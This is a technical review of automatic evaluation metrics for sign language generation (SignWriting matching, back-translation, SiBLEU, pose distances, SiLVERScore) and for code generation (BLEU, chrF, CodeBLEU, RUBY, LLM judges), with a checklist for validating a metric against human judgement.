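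Software can draw written signs but can't run them. CDM's matching would be easy to apply to FSW, which already lists every symbol's position. A program could pair the symbols, allow one shift for the whole sign with a tolerance of a few units, and compute F1. It would have to drop CDM's allowance for changes of size, which could hide a misplaced symbol in a two-symbol sign. "Hello" would then score 100 with its symbols in the other order or its hand one unit off, and 50 with the wrong hand or the hand 200 units away. The three-symbol sign missing its head symbol, which BLEU scored at 5.6 after recentring, would score 80. But "Hello" without its movement would score 66.7, more than with the wrong hand. The metric would also compare only the drawings, so if a signer can write the same sign in two ways, one version would still be a poor match for the other.

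## Scoring movement that has no written form

Most sign language generation systems produce movement as a list of poses, one for each video frame, rather than SignWriting or glosses. A pose lists the positions of points on the body, hands and face. In *SignVerse-2M* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about two million signing clips in more than 55 sign languages, a pose has 128 points. Each point has two coordinates and a confidence value, so each frame has 384 numbers. At 24 frames a second, a three-second sentence has 27,648 numbers and nothing that BLEU or chrF could treat as a word. Researchers therefore either translate the movement into text and score the text, or convert the movement into numbered codes and score the codes as if they were words.

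### Back-translation

In back-translation, a second model reads the generated poses and writes a sentence in a spoken language. BLEU then compares this sentence with the generator's input. The method needs no recording of a human signer, but a low score can come from the generator, the translator or BLEU itself. The scores below use SacreBLEU's default smoothing and assume the generator's input is "the nurse opened the door slowly".

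| Generated signing | Translator's sentence | BLEU | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse closes the door | the nurse closed the door slowly | 38.0 | Generator |
| Correct | the nurse closed the door slowly | 38.0 | Translator |
| Correct | the nurse slowly opened the door | 39.8 | BLEU |
| The nurse closes the door | the nurse opened the door slowly | 100 | Generator, hidden by the translator |

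The last case is the most dangerous because the score gives no sign of a problem. *SiLVERScore* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generator that signs "John gave Mary a book" when the input was "Mary gave John a book". In many sign languages, the direction of the verb's movement shows who gives and who receives. If the translator misses the direction and writes the more expected "Mary gave John a book", BLEU is perfect.

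Scoring a human signer with the same translator separates some of these effects. If G is the BLEU score of the generated signing and H is the score of the human signing, then

100 − G = (100 − H) + (H − G)

When signing is translated into text and scored with BLEU, even correct signing loses points because of the translator and BLEU. *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (Jiang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for sentences in three sign languages used in Switzerland. Human signing scored 15.05, and the best of three generators scored 6.89. The generator fell 93.11 points short of 100, but human signing also fell 84.95 short. Only 8.16 points separate them, and some of that gap may also come from the translator, since one trained on human movement may do worse on the slightly unnatural movement of a machine.

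#### The translator's share

Sign language translation models can keep much of their BLEU score when the signer's hands are hidden. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on videos of human signers with parts of the picture masked. With both hands masked, three of the six kept 80 to 83 per cent of their BLEU score on Phoenix-2014T, a set of German weather forecasts. With the hands and face masked, five of the six still scored 7.3 points on average. By comparison, the best and worst models differed by only 2.5 points on intact videos. When the researchers replaced the whole picture with noise, no model scored above 1.2.

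Weather forecasts are repetitive, so a model that has learned their usual wording can fill in much of a sentence from a few cues. Ranum and colleagues also found that 37 per cent of the BLEU score came from function words such as prepositions, which sign languages often leave out. A generator that makes poor handshapes could therefore lose few points in back-translation, because the translator hardly uses the hands. The study masked human signing and did not score any generators, so the size of this effect for generated movement is unknown.

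#### BLEU's share

Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, measured how much the wording of a translation affects its score. They took the sentences that four translators had written for Phoenix-2014T, had a language model paraphrase them, and scored both versions against the original references. For the best translator, BLEU fell from 28.2 to 12.7 (55 per cent) and chrF from 50.5 to 43.3 (14 per cent). BLEURT, a learned metric that compares meaning, rose slightly from 0.597 to 0.604. The study had no human raters, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, but the rise in BLEURT suggests that most did not.

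The choice of text metric can also change which system looks better. One translator scored higher than another on BLEU (23.7 to 22.2) but lower on BLEURT (0.484 to 0.542). Yazdani and colleagues suspect that learned metrics such as BLEURT and language-model graders give too much credit to fluent sentences with wrong details, which a translator that guesses will often produce.

Ranum and colleagues propose scoring the recovered text with multiple-choice questions. A language model writes the questions from the reference, then tries to answer them from the translation alone, and the score is the share it gets right. On pairs of sentences with similar words, this method scored a true paraphrase above a pair with different meanings 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for BLEU. This reduces the effect of wording, but the translator's errors still affect the score.

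#### Back-translation in 2026

Despite these problems, back-translation is still the usual test of whether generated signing has the right meaning. Fang and colleagues use it as their main test for SignVerse-2M. Their larger model scored 10.10 BLEU on American Sign Language, and an older design trained on the same data scored 8.55. They then used three programs to turn one set of generated poses into realistic video, and translating the videos back gave scores of 8.60, 9.28 and 10.01. Changing only the program moved BLEU by up to 1.41 points, almost as much as the 1.55-point difference between the two generators.

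Fang and colleagues also compare languages, reporting scores of 10.10 for American Sign Language and 8.80 for British Sign Language. They take the lower score as a sign that the British data are harder for the generator. But they trained a separate translator for each language, so the lower score may instead come from a weaker British translator.

*The Impact of VAE Design on Latent Pose Representations* (2026) uses the translator from a 2025 competition in sign language production, which removes one source of difference between its scores and those of other papers that use the same translator. *Semantic Residual Vector Quantization for Sign Language Generation* (2026) repeats its test with a second translator, and its new system beat an older one on every BLEU and ROUGE score with both. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one translator, although two translators that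 both make little use of the hands could favor the same system while missing errors in its hand movements.

Back-translation scores also don't measure whether people can understand the signing. *SignFLIP* (An, Tan and colleagues, 2026) raised BLEU on American Sign Language from the previous 3.95 to 7.10. Professional signers rated 15 samples from 1 to 5 on accuracy and quality of movement. SignFLIP averaged 1.69, while human movement in the same stick-figure format averaged 3.48. The signers did not rate the older systems, so their ratings can't confirm the improvement, but they show that SignFLIP was still far from usable signing.

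### BLEU over movement codes

Zuo, Potamias and colleagues (2026), in *MaDiS*, a paper from January 2026 about a sign generator of that name, object that back-translation adds errors of its own and judges a visual language through text. Their alternative, SiBLEU, needs no translator. It relies on a tokeniser for movement, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder network compresses every four frames of movement into one vector. The upper body, left hand and right hand each have their own encoder.
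2. The tokeniser compares the vector with a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and picks the nearest one. The number of that entry becomes the token.
3. A decoder network turns a sequence of tokens back into movement.

A language model can then learn to write movement tokens from a sentence, much as it would write words. A clip of 400 frames becomes 100 tokens for each body part. SiBLEU is the ordinary BLEU score between the generated tokens and the tokens of the human recording, calculated separately for the body and the hands.

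#### The old failures in a new alphabet

The numbers in a codebook are only labels, so code 212 may produce nearly the same movement as code 87 and a completely different one from code 213. BLEU treats every code that differs from the reference as equally wrong. If no codes repeat, one wrong code in the middle of a 20-code sequence gives a BLEU score of 85.8, whether the finger is a millimetre off or the hand is in the wrong place. A movement close to the border between two codes can also switch from one to the other after a change too small to see, which is the same problem that coordinates caused in SignWriting.

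Zuo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SEEL*, a later paper with the same first author, describe this flaw in the training of such models, where the usual target also treats all wrong codes alike. They keep that target but add a second one that gives partial credit. For each candidate code, they put the code into the sequence, decode it and measure the average error d of the body's joints over 16 frames. The candidate's share of the credit is

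q(k) = e^(−d(k)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−d(j)/τ)

where τ sets how fast credit falls as the error grows. With errors of 10, 12 and 40 millimetres and τ = 10, three candidates would get 53.5, 43.8 and 2.7 per cent. Codes much worse than the reference get nothing. SEEL uses these shares only in training, but a version of SiBLEU could use them to score near misses.

Timing causes a different kind of failure. If a generated clip begins exactly four frames late, a 20-code sequence gains one extra code at the start and still scores 94.9. If the clip begins two frames late, each code covers a different stretch of movement, and many of them may change. Signing at a different speed lowers the score more. If slower signing makes each of the 20 codes appear twice in a row, no run of three codes matches, and the score with default smoothing is 6.8, although a viewer would see the same signs.

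SiBLEU also misses timing errors between body parts because it scores each part separately. If the right hand makes its whole movement four frames late while the rest of the body stays on time, the right hand's sequence still scores 94.9. SignBLEU's channel n-grams are designed to catch this kind of error.

Matching codes don't guarantee matching content either. *Do Motion Tokenizers for Co-Speech Gesture Generation Encode Gesture Semantics?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recover properties of a gesture from its codes. They reached an F1 of about 0.5 for properties such as size and speed, but only about 0.1 for the gesture's type and communicative function. The study covered gestures that accompany speech, not signing, and F1 scores are hard to compare across properties with different numbers of categories, so the result only suggests that signing codes may have a similar problem.

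#### The evidence for SiBLEU

Zuo and colleagues asked five professional signers of Chinese Sign Language to rate from 1 to 10 how well signing matched its text. The signers rated 15 outputs from MaDiS and 15 from SOKE, an older generator, alongside human recordings. MaDiS averaged 6.9, SOKE 4.6 and human movement shown in the same format 8.4. The researchers report that the ratings had a strong rank correlation with SiBLEU and a weaker one with a distance measure that uses dynamic time warping (DTW). DTW lines up the frames of two recordings in order and lets one frame pair with several, so a slow signer can match a fast one.

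Comparing two generators of clearly different quality is an easy test for a metric, because any metric that scores MaDiS outputs higher will correlate with the ratings. MaDiS also learned to produce the same codes that SiBLEU counts.

The scores are also very low. On the Chinese test set, MaDiS has a SiBLEU of 4.87 for the body and 4.08 for the hands, and SOKE has 2.71 and 2.27. Professionals rated MaDiS's signing 6.9 out of 10, even though it shares almost none of its longer code sequences with the reference. Differences between scores this low may depend heavily on a few common sequences, such as those for resting hands.

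SiBLEU works better when the tokeniser stays the same. In two experiments, Zuo and colleagues compared five versions of MaDiS that differed in training or in the order in which they generated codes. SiBLEU, the DTW error and SiCLIP gave the five versions the same ranking each time. SiCLIP measures how often a model trained on human signing and its text matches a generated clip to the right sentence.

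SiBLEU stops agreeing with the other metrics when systems use different tokenisers. On all three test sets, the generator MoMask++ had a better SiCLIP score and a lower DTW error for the body than a version of MotionGPT adapted to signing, but its SiBLEU for the body was lower (1.53 against 2.26 on the Chinese set, for example). For the hands, MoMask++ had the lower DTW error on two of the three sets. Systems that generate movement without codes have no SiBLEU score. Researchers could avoid both problems by passing every system's finished movement through one published encoder and scoring the resulting codes.

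### Comparing the movement itself

The pose-evaluation study by Jiang and colleagues compared back-translation with metrics that score one movement directly against another. Some of these metrics measure the distance between body points. Others compare embeddings (vectors from a trained network), as CLIPScore does for drawings of written signs.

#### Finding the same sign

Jiang and colleagues first tested the metrics on recordings of single signs in American Sign Language. For each recording, a metric ranked a pool of others by their distance from it, and about one in five of the pool showed the same sign. The metric's score is its mean average precision, which is 100 per cent if recordings of the same sign always rank above all the others and roughly 20 per cent if the order is random. The final test used 169 signs and 48 variants of the distance metrics.

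| Metric | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Distance frame by frame, older published settings | 26% |
| Distance with DTW, older published settings | 27% |
| Best frame-by-frame distance, hands only | 45% |
| Best distance with DTW, hands only | 55% |
| SignCLIP embeddings, trained on many sign languages | 50% |
| SignCLIP embeddings, trained further on American signs | 91% |

The older distances did little better than chance. How well a distance did depended on small decisions about which body points to include, what value to use when the camera lost a point, and whether to cut off the still frames at the start and end. A paper that reports only "DTW error" therefore leaves out as much as one that reports BLEU without its tokeniser. The best distances used only the hands. That suits this test, but these distances can't separate signs that differ only in the face.

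#### Deaf signers' ratings

The second test used whole sentences. Thirteen native deaf signers gave 11,471 ratings from 0 to 100 to human signing and the output of three systems. The first system, sign.mt, looks up recorded signs in a dictionary, joins them and fingerspells missing words. The second is a version of sign.mt that leaves those words out. The third, Sockeye, is a neural network that generates the poses directly. Human signing averaged 76.6, the two dictionary systems 22.0 and 30.1, and Sockeye 5.1.

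The table gives rank correlations with the signers' ratings of individual sentences, first for all three systems together and then within each one. "Likelihood" is a form of back-translation in which the translator generates no text and only computes how probable the original sentence is, given the movement, so differences in wording can't lower the score.

| Metric | All systems | sign.mt | sign.mt, second version | Sockeye |
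|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned DTW distance, hands only | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Older DTW distance | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| SignCLIP, movement against movement | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| SignCLIP, movement against text | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| Back-translation, BLEU | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation, chrF | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Back-translation, BLEURT | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
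| Back-translation, likelihood | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| One signer against another | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The tuned distance looks as good as a human rater in the first column, but mostly because it separates Sockeye's very poor output from the rest. It is close to useless within a single system. Likelihood is the best metric, or within 0.01 of the best, within every system. So the tuned distance is better suited to comparing two very different systems, and likelihood to finding a system's worst sentences.

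Jiang and colleagues chose the distance settings on American signs before they compared the metrics with any ratings, so the 0.76 is not the result of trying many settings on the same data. The comparison with human raters is less reliable, because the 0.77 is the agreement between two individual signers, while the 0.76 is the metric's agreement with the average of several signers. An average varies less than one signer's ratings.

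Likelihood also scores the first version of sign.mt well above the second, although the signers preferred the second and BLEU scored it higher. The fingerspelling is a plausible cause. A translator can recover a word from its letters, but the signers found long stretches of spelling so tiresome that the researchers changed the system.

Some distances even give good scores to bad signing. A frame-by-frame distance gave Sockeye the smallest error of the three systems, and the distance's overall correlation with the ratings was −0.41. When a network cannot determine the right movement, it often produces an average of many possible ones. An and colleagues saw their generated hand movements "collapse toward mean poses". Such movement is never far from any reference, even when no one can read it.

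As future work, Jiang and colleagues suggest a metric closer to BLEU. A program would split the signing in two clips into individual signs, then match signs between the clips by the similarity of their embeddings. This would extend to video the similarity matching that already works for written signs.

#### SiLVERScore

Single embeddings of long clips did badly in the sentence test, possibly because one vector can't represent ten seconds of signing. Imai and colleagues built their metric, SiLVERScore, on CiCo, a model that compares short stretches of video with individual words before combining the results. SiLVERScore compares the generated video with the original sentence, so it doesn't need a translator or a human recording.

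The main test of SiLVERScore was whether a metric scores a human video higher with its own sentence than with a random one. SiLVERScore did so 99 per cent of the time on both Phoenix-2014T, which is in German Sign Language, and CSL-Daily, a set of everyday phrases in Chinese Sign Language. Back-translation with BLEU did so 72 per cent of the time on Phoenix-2014T. But BLEU on single words did so 95 per cent of the time there and 99 per cent on CSL-Daily, where its scores for matching and random pairs overlapped slightly less than SiLVERScore's. A random sentence is also a much cruder error than a generator usually makes.

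Imai and colleagues also had a language model reorder the words of sentences without changing their meaning. SiLVERScore's scores for the original and reordered versions overlapped by 83 to 88 per cent, the most of any metric. This tolerance is useful when the meaning stays the same, but it may extend to reorderings that change the meaning, such as "Mary gave John a book" and "John gave Mary a book". The paper opens with such a pair, but the experiments don't include any.

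In a third test, BLEU scores fell as signing became more expressive (a correlation of −0.20), while SiLVERScore stayed level. The researchers measured expressiveness by adding up the intensity of every sign in a sentence, so longer sentences count as more expressive. Yazdani and colleagues found that text metrics fall as sentences get longer, which may explain part of the drop. Nobody has yet compared SiLVERScore with signers' ratings.

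The biggest problem with embeddings is that they work poorly on new data. Imai and colleagues took SignCLIP, the largest model of its kind at the time, trained it further on two collections of American signs, and tested whether it could find recordings of given words in a third. The right recording was among its top five results for 0.05 per cent of the words. After training on the third collection itself, the figure was 27.1 per cent. They therefore train a separate SiLVERScore model for each dataset, so scores on different datasets come from different metrics and can't be compared. Jiang and colleagues' tuned distance worked better on new data. With settings chosen on American signs, it had correlations of 0.73 to 0.79 with the ratings in each of the three Swiss sign languages, though Sockeye's poor output again helped raise them.

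## Checking a metric against human judgement

The people who design a metric usually run its first test, and they choose the data and the metrics to compare it with. Anyone who wants to use it on a new kind of output still has to find out whether it agrees with human judgement there, and how large a difference in score must be to mean anything. *Out of the BLEU* addresses both questions for program code. Evtikhiev and colleagues, who had no metric of their own to defend, tested BLEU, chrF, CodeBLEU, RUBY (a code metric described below) and two word metrics, METEOR and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

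### Grading Python code

The main dataset was CoNaLa, whose answers are mostly single lines of Python. Five models answered its 472 test tasks: a simple baseline, three versions of the TranX model, and Codex. The first TranX learned only from CoNaLa's curated examples. The second also learned from a larger set collected automatically from Stack Overflow, and the third added a step that reorders the model's candidate answers. Codex was not trained on CoNaLa but was given three examples in its prompt.

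Sixteen programmers graded the answers one at a time, without knowing which model had written them and with reference answers mixed in. An answer got 0 if it was irrelevant, 1 if writing the code from scratch would be easier, 2 if it needed significant changes, 3 if it needed slight ones and 4 if it solved the problem. Each answer received 4.5 grades on average, and an algorithm combined these into a single grade. The table shows the results, with the grades multiplied by 25 to fit a 100-point scale.

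| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | RUBY | chrF | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.37 | 30.97 | 43.32 | 17.51 | 8.74 |
| TranX, CoNaLa only | 28.58 | 33.02 | 43.52 | 28.30 | 26.69 |
| TranX, extra data | 31.48 | 34.07 | 44.81 | 31.14 | 35.22 |
| TranX, extra data and re-sorting | 33.14 | 34.33 | 46.26 | 32.67 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 46.58 | 57.70 | 42.84 | 59.85 |

BLEU scored Codex about the same as the best version of TranX, although the graders scored Codex almost 20 points higher. CodeBLEU showed Codex's lead but gave the three versions of TranX nearly the same score. RUBY scored the baseline nearly the same as the first two versions of TranX, although the graders rated those versions three and four times as high as the baseline. chrF, ROUGE-L and METEOR ranked all five models in the same order as the graders.

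### How large a difference has to be

Evtikhiev and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether differences between two models' scores were significant. They drew 472 tasks with replacement from the set of 472, recomputed both models' scores on that sample, and repeated this 1,000 times. A difference counts as significant if the same model scores higher in at least 95 per cent of the samples. Both models are scored on the same tasks, so a sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores but has little effect on the difference. The method also works for corpus-level BLEU, unlike simpler tests on item scores.

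Five models make only ten pairs, too few to estimate how often a metric goes wrong. The researchers therefore built synthetic models. They improved a model by replacing its worst-graded answers with the best-graded answers that any model had given to the same tasks, and worsened it by doing the reverse. They replaced between 1 and 30 per cent of the answers, which produced about 3,300 pairs of models. For each pair, they checked whether the metric and the graders agreed on which model was better, or agreed that there was no significant difference.

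| Difference between the two models' scores | BLEU disagrees | CodeBLEU disagrees | chrF disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 85.5% | 80.9% | 64.7% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 2.7% | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 17.95% | 16.53% | 8.49% |

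Much of BLEU's poor total comes from the first row. About three-fifths of its disagreements with the graders are pairs that BLEU scored as ties but the graders could tell apart. A tie in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

The figures in the second row are low compared with the third because they cover only the small differences that passed the bootstrap test. Two-thirds of the BLEU differences under two points did not pass, and counting those as well makes the smallest differences the least reliable.

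The researchers advise ignoring differences under five points on CoNaLa, because every metric disagreed with the graders too often when the difference was between two and five points. A five-point difference is enough for chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY, which were wrong in less than 5 per cent of cases between five and ten points. BLEU was wrong in 12 per cent of cases in that range, so by the same standard a BLEU lead on CoNaLa has to reach ten points.

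The percentages don't measure how often a metric would make an error when comparing two real, unrelated models. A synthetic model shares most of its answers with its parent, and the rest were swapped based on the graders' marks, so the human judgement in each comparison is unusually clear.

The second dataset, Card2Code Hearthstone, gave a different threshold. Each of its 66 test items is a card from the game Hearthstone, to be implemented as a Python class. The researchers compared two models, NL2Code and GCNN, and left out Codex because it reproduced the reference classes, which it had evidently seen in training. Four graders marked every answer, and the researchers built synthetic models as before.

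They concluded that differences below two points don't count on this dataset, but BLEU was also unreliable at much larger differences. BLEU scored NL2Code 5.3 points above GCNN, a significant lead, while the graders' scores of 68.2 and 65.5 were too close to rank the two models with 95 per cent confidence. BLEU and the graders disagreed on 27.3 per cent of the synthetic pairs that differed by four BLEU points or more. A threshold applies only to the metric and dataset it was measured on, so two or five points are only a minimum elsewhere.

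### Why chrF did better

CoNaLa's short answers probably account for much of chrF's advantage. Take the reference `max(d.values())`, which has eight tokens if each name, dot and bracket counts as one. The output `max(d.value())` misspells the right method, while `max(d.keys())` uses the wrong method and finds the largest key instead of the largest value. Both score 50.0 on BLEU because each has one wrong token in the same place. On chrF, the misspelling scores 75.6 and the wrong method 40.9. A grader judging helpfulness would probably rank them in the same order.

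The structural metrics had little structure to compare, since a single line of code has a tiny syntax tree. Codex's BLEU score may also have been lower because it was not trained on CoNaLa. The TranX models had learned the dataset's conventions, and writing a line in a different but equally good way breaks many more matching token sequences than character sequences.

These advantages shrink with longer code. The Hearthstone classes share most of their structure, and the two models had chrF scores of 80.76 and 80.60. On the synthetic Hearthstone pairs, chrF disagreed with the graders 28.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for ROUGE-L, 45.1 per cent for BLEU and 62.5 per cent for CodeBLEU.

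BLEU and chrF may be less reliable for stronger models, which can solve a task in ways that look nothing like the reference. In *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, Atharva Naik ran ten models on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 78.6 per cent of the problems and CodeQwen 61.9 per cent, but CodeQwen scored higher on both BLEU (31.7 to 24.6) and chrF (48.7 to 44.5), though the formula the paper prints for chrF isn't the usual one. Codex and TranX are much weaker than the models people use in 2026, so chrF's good result on CoNaLa is weak evidence of how well it would compare two current systems.

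### Code migration and code summaries

Two older studies examined the same question for related tasks. In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) studied programs that translate Java into C#. They used 34,209 methods from nine projects that developers had already translated by hand. For each translation system, they sampled 375 methods, and an experienced developer scored each machine translation from 0 (useless) to 4 (does the same as the reference). The rank correlation between BLEU and these scores was 0.658, 0.523 and 0.570 for three systems. Evtikhiev and colleagues cited the average of these, 0.583.

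Two of their cases show where BLEU's errors come from. One system put an opening brace in the middle of a call, so its output does not compile, but it scores 67.3 BLEU. A correct translation that uses a `for` loop where the reference has `foreach` scores only 40.

Tran and colleagues also applied the reordering trick of Callison-Burch and colleagues to one system's translations. The average BLEU stayed the same, but the developer's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1.

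Their replacement, RUBY, compares two programs at the deepest level that both allow:

1. If it can build a dependence graph of both programs, which records how data and control pass between statements, it returns 1 minus the edit distance between the graphs divided by their combined size.
2. If it can only parse them, it does the same with their syntax trees.
3. Otherwise it returns 1 minus the token edit distance divided by the length of the longer program.

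RUBY's correlations with the developer's scores were 0.764, 0.815 and 0.747, averaging 0.775. But one person gave all the scores, and the researchers chose the order of RUBY's levels after seeing which level correlated best on the same systems.

RUBY's levels also have different scales. Two strings with no token in common can score 0, but two trees of the same shape score at least 0.5 even if every node differs, because replacing n nodes takes n edits and the combined size is 2n. An answer can therefore gain points by being easy to parse. This may partly explain why, on CoNaLa, RUBY gave 43.32 to a baseline that the graders rated 8.74. RUBY had the highest total disagreement of the six metrics there, 19.21 per cent, and so did worse than BLEU, which it had clearly beaten on the task its inventors used.

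The other study concerned code summaries, the short English descriptions that programmers attach to functions. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) collected ratings from 226 people and introduced the synthetic-model method that Evtikhiev and colleagues later used. They found that a score difference of less than two points is unreliable for every metric. Between two and five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, but corpus-level BLEU did not, even though summaries are English prose and should suit BLEU better than code does.

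Haque, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, point out that when a reference summary says "delete", word-overlap metrics penalise "remove" as heavily as "add". They paid 30 professional Java programmers to judge summaries of 210 methods. BLEU scores matched the programmers' judgements of similarity less closely than most of the other metrics did. SentenceBERT, which compares embeddings of whole sentences, had the highest correlation with those judgements, about 14 per cent higher than BLEU's.

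Roy and colleagues also had programmers rate the reference summaries, since a metric that rewards similarity to a poor reference rewards poor summaries. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) uses their ratings to test a metric that compares the summary with the code itself.

### Scorers that use trained models

In *MATCH*, Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) compared the older metrics with scorers that use trained models. CodeBERTScore pairs each token with the one in the other program that has the most similar embedding. ICE-Score uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to grade the code. CodeScore uses a language model trained to predict how many tests a program passes. The new metric, MATCH, turns the task description and the program into vectors and measures how close their directions are. Training pulls the vectors together for good programs and pushes them apart for bad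 ones.

The table gives rank correlations for Python. The first column is based on whether old Codex programs pass all their tests, the second on the share of about 100 tests that programs from several models pass, and the third on the CoNaLa grades from *Out of the BLEU*.

| Scorer | HumanEval tests | MBPP-Eval tests | CoNaLa graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
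| chrF | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| ICE-Score | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| CodeScore, without a reference | – | 0.49 | – |
| MATCH | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

chrF again beats BLEU and CodeBLEU in every column, but its figures depend heavily on the target. It follows the graders much better than it predicts passing tests. The graders gave high marks to answers that needed a small repair, and such answers tend to resemble the reference, whereas a test fails them outright. Naik's study found a similar split for CodeBERTScore, which correlated only 0.16 with passing tests but 0.72 with a measure of editing effort. That measure is itself the character similarity between output and reference, however, so the second figure compares two kinds of resemblance.

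MATCH has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on part of each benchmark and the overlap metrics were not trained. Ghoummaid and colleagues split the HumanEval data at random. If they split it by program rather than by problem, MATCH's training data included other solutions to the test problems. They say its performance on entirely new kinds of task is uncertain. ICE-Score needs no training, and Python was its weakest language. In Java, JavaScript and C++, its correlations were between 0.44 and 0.50, while chrF's were between 0.33 and 0.35.

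Language-model judges have done better than this on other tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a review, cites a study of code translation in which a judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.34 for chrF++, the best older metric. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that although judges follow human preferences on average, they are sensitive to the choice of model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

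Judges also differ in strictness. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty Verilog modules. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty modules but rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones. If a code generator is right 80 per cent of the time and each judge misses 3.5 per cent of its errors, the most lenient judge would report a success rate of 79 per cent and the strictest 34 per cent. Scores from language-model judges are therefore comparable only when the judge and prompt are the same, and even then they may favour the generator whose style the judge accepts more readily.

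People also disagree with each other, which complicates the comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues for comparing the judge's agreement with the pooled human label to individual people's agreement with that label. It reports agreement separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. A judge can look excellent overall because most items are easy.

### Corpus scores and single outputs

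On the CoNaLa data, BLEU and chrF correlate with human grades much more strongly at the corpus level than at the item level. Across the five models in the first table, BLEU's correlation with the grades is 0.85, on the border of Reiter's High band. Ghoummaid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 when they compared individual answers using the same grades. For chrF, the correlation is 0.995 across models and 0.63 across individual answers.

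A metric can correlate well with human judgement over a whole corpus even when its scores for single outputs are nearly useless, because averaging cancels most of the errors. If BLEU is typically off by 30 points on a single answer, too high as often as too low, its average over 472 answers is off by only about 30/√472, or 1.4 points. A researcher who uses such scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a model, is relying on the unreliable single-output scores.

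Errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many outputs are scored. BLEU consistently underrates Codex, and a correlation of 0.85 over five models can hide this because one of the five, a very weak baseline, is easy to tell from the rest. Without the baseline, the correlation falls to 0.78.

Some of the item-level weakness comes from the human grades. Evtikhiev and colleagues declined to judge the metrics answer by answer because they had only about 4.5 grades per answer, and translation research suggests that stable item scores need at least 15. But noisy grades lower every metric's correlation, and chrF still reached 0.63 with the same grades.

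Averaging also assumes that quality rises linearly with the score, which Evtikhiev and colleagues questioned using two hypothetical models. In the CoNaLa table, the graders' score rises by 1.1 points per BLEU point from the baseline to the first TranX, and by 2.9 from the first TranX to the third. One BLEU point therefore represents more than twice as much improvement at the higher end. Plotting the average grade for groups of outputs with similar scores would show the shape of the curve before anyone takes an overall average.

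### What each kind of check can show

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring small edits whose effect is known | Whether harmful changes lower the score more than harmless ones | How often real models make those errors |
| Scoring random pairs | What score unrelated outputs get, and so where the scale starts | Whether the metric can rank two good outputs |
| Searching a collection for the nearest items | Whether close matches come first | Anything, unless someone has defined closeness beforehand |
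| Human ratings | Whether the score follows what people value | Which errors the raters overlook |
| Test results | Whether the score predicts working code | The value of near misses, and errors that the tests don't catch |

A test that uses known edits has to include harmful ones. When Naik renamed the variables in the models' programs, CodeBERTScore fell only from 0.879 to 0.847, and the ranking of the outputs was almost unchanged. That is a good result for a harmless edit, but it did not show that the same metric barely predicts whether a program works.

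How low a metric's scores go in practice matters just as much. On MBPP, WizardCoder solved 1.2 per cent of the problems and had a CodeBERTScore of 75.2 out of 100, while GPT-4 solved 80.2 per cent and had 86.2. A CodeBERTScore of 75 can therefore look like a good result when the model solved almost none of the problems. The same two models had BLEU scores of 3.6 and 30.1.

Fluent readers' ratings of a few hundred signs would be better evidence for judging a SignWriting metric than the search of SignBank, because that search did not define closeness.

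### Choosing and reporting a metric

A researcher with a new kind of structured output could proceed as follows.

1. **Decide what the score should stand for.** Working code, little repair work and a faithful copy of a page are different targets. If the output can run, run it, and keep similarity scores for comparing the outputs that fail.
2. **Fix the string before the metric.** Choose the tokens and the standard form, and publish the code that produces them.
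3. **Score edited copies.** Take a few dozen references and make several harmless and several harmful changes to each. Reject any metric that often ranks a harmful change above a harmless one.
4. **Find the ends of the scale.** Score random pairs, and also a second human version of the same items where one exists.
5. **Collect ratings from people who can read the notation.** Use outputs from the systems under comparison, hide references among them, and ask about the target chosen in step 1. With four or five ratings per item, draw conclusions about systems only.
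6. **Check the agreement at the level of use.** Compute it within each system as well as across systems, and repeat it without the weakest one.
7. **Test the difference.** Run a paired bootstrap, and use a stricter threshold when there are many comparisons. Naik divided the usual 0.05 by 90 for 90 comparisons. Then check from the ratings how large a difference has to be before people notice it.
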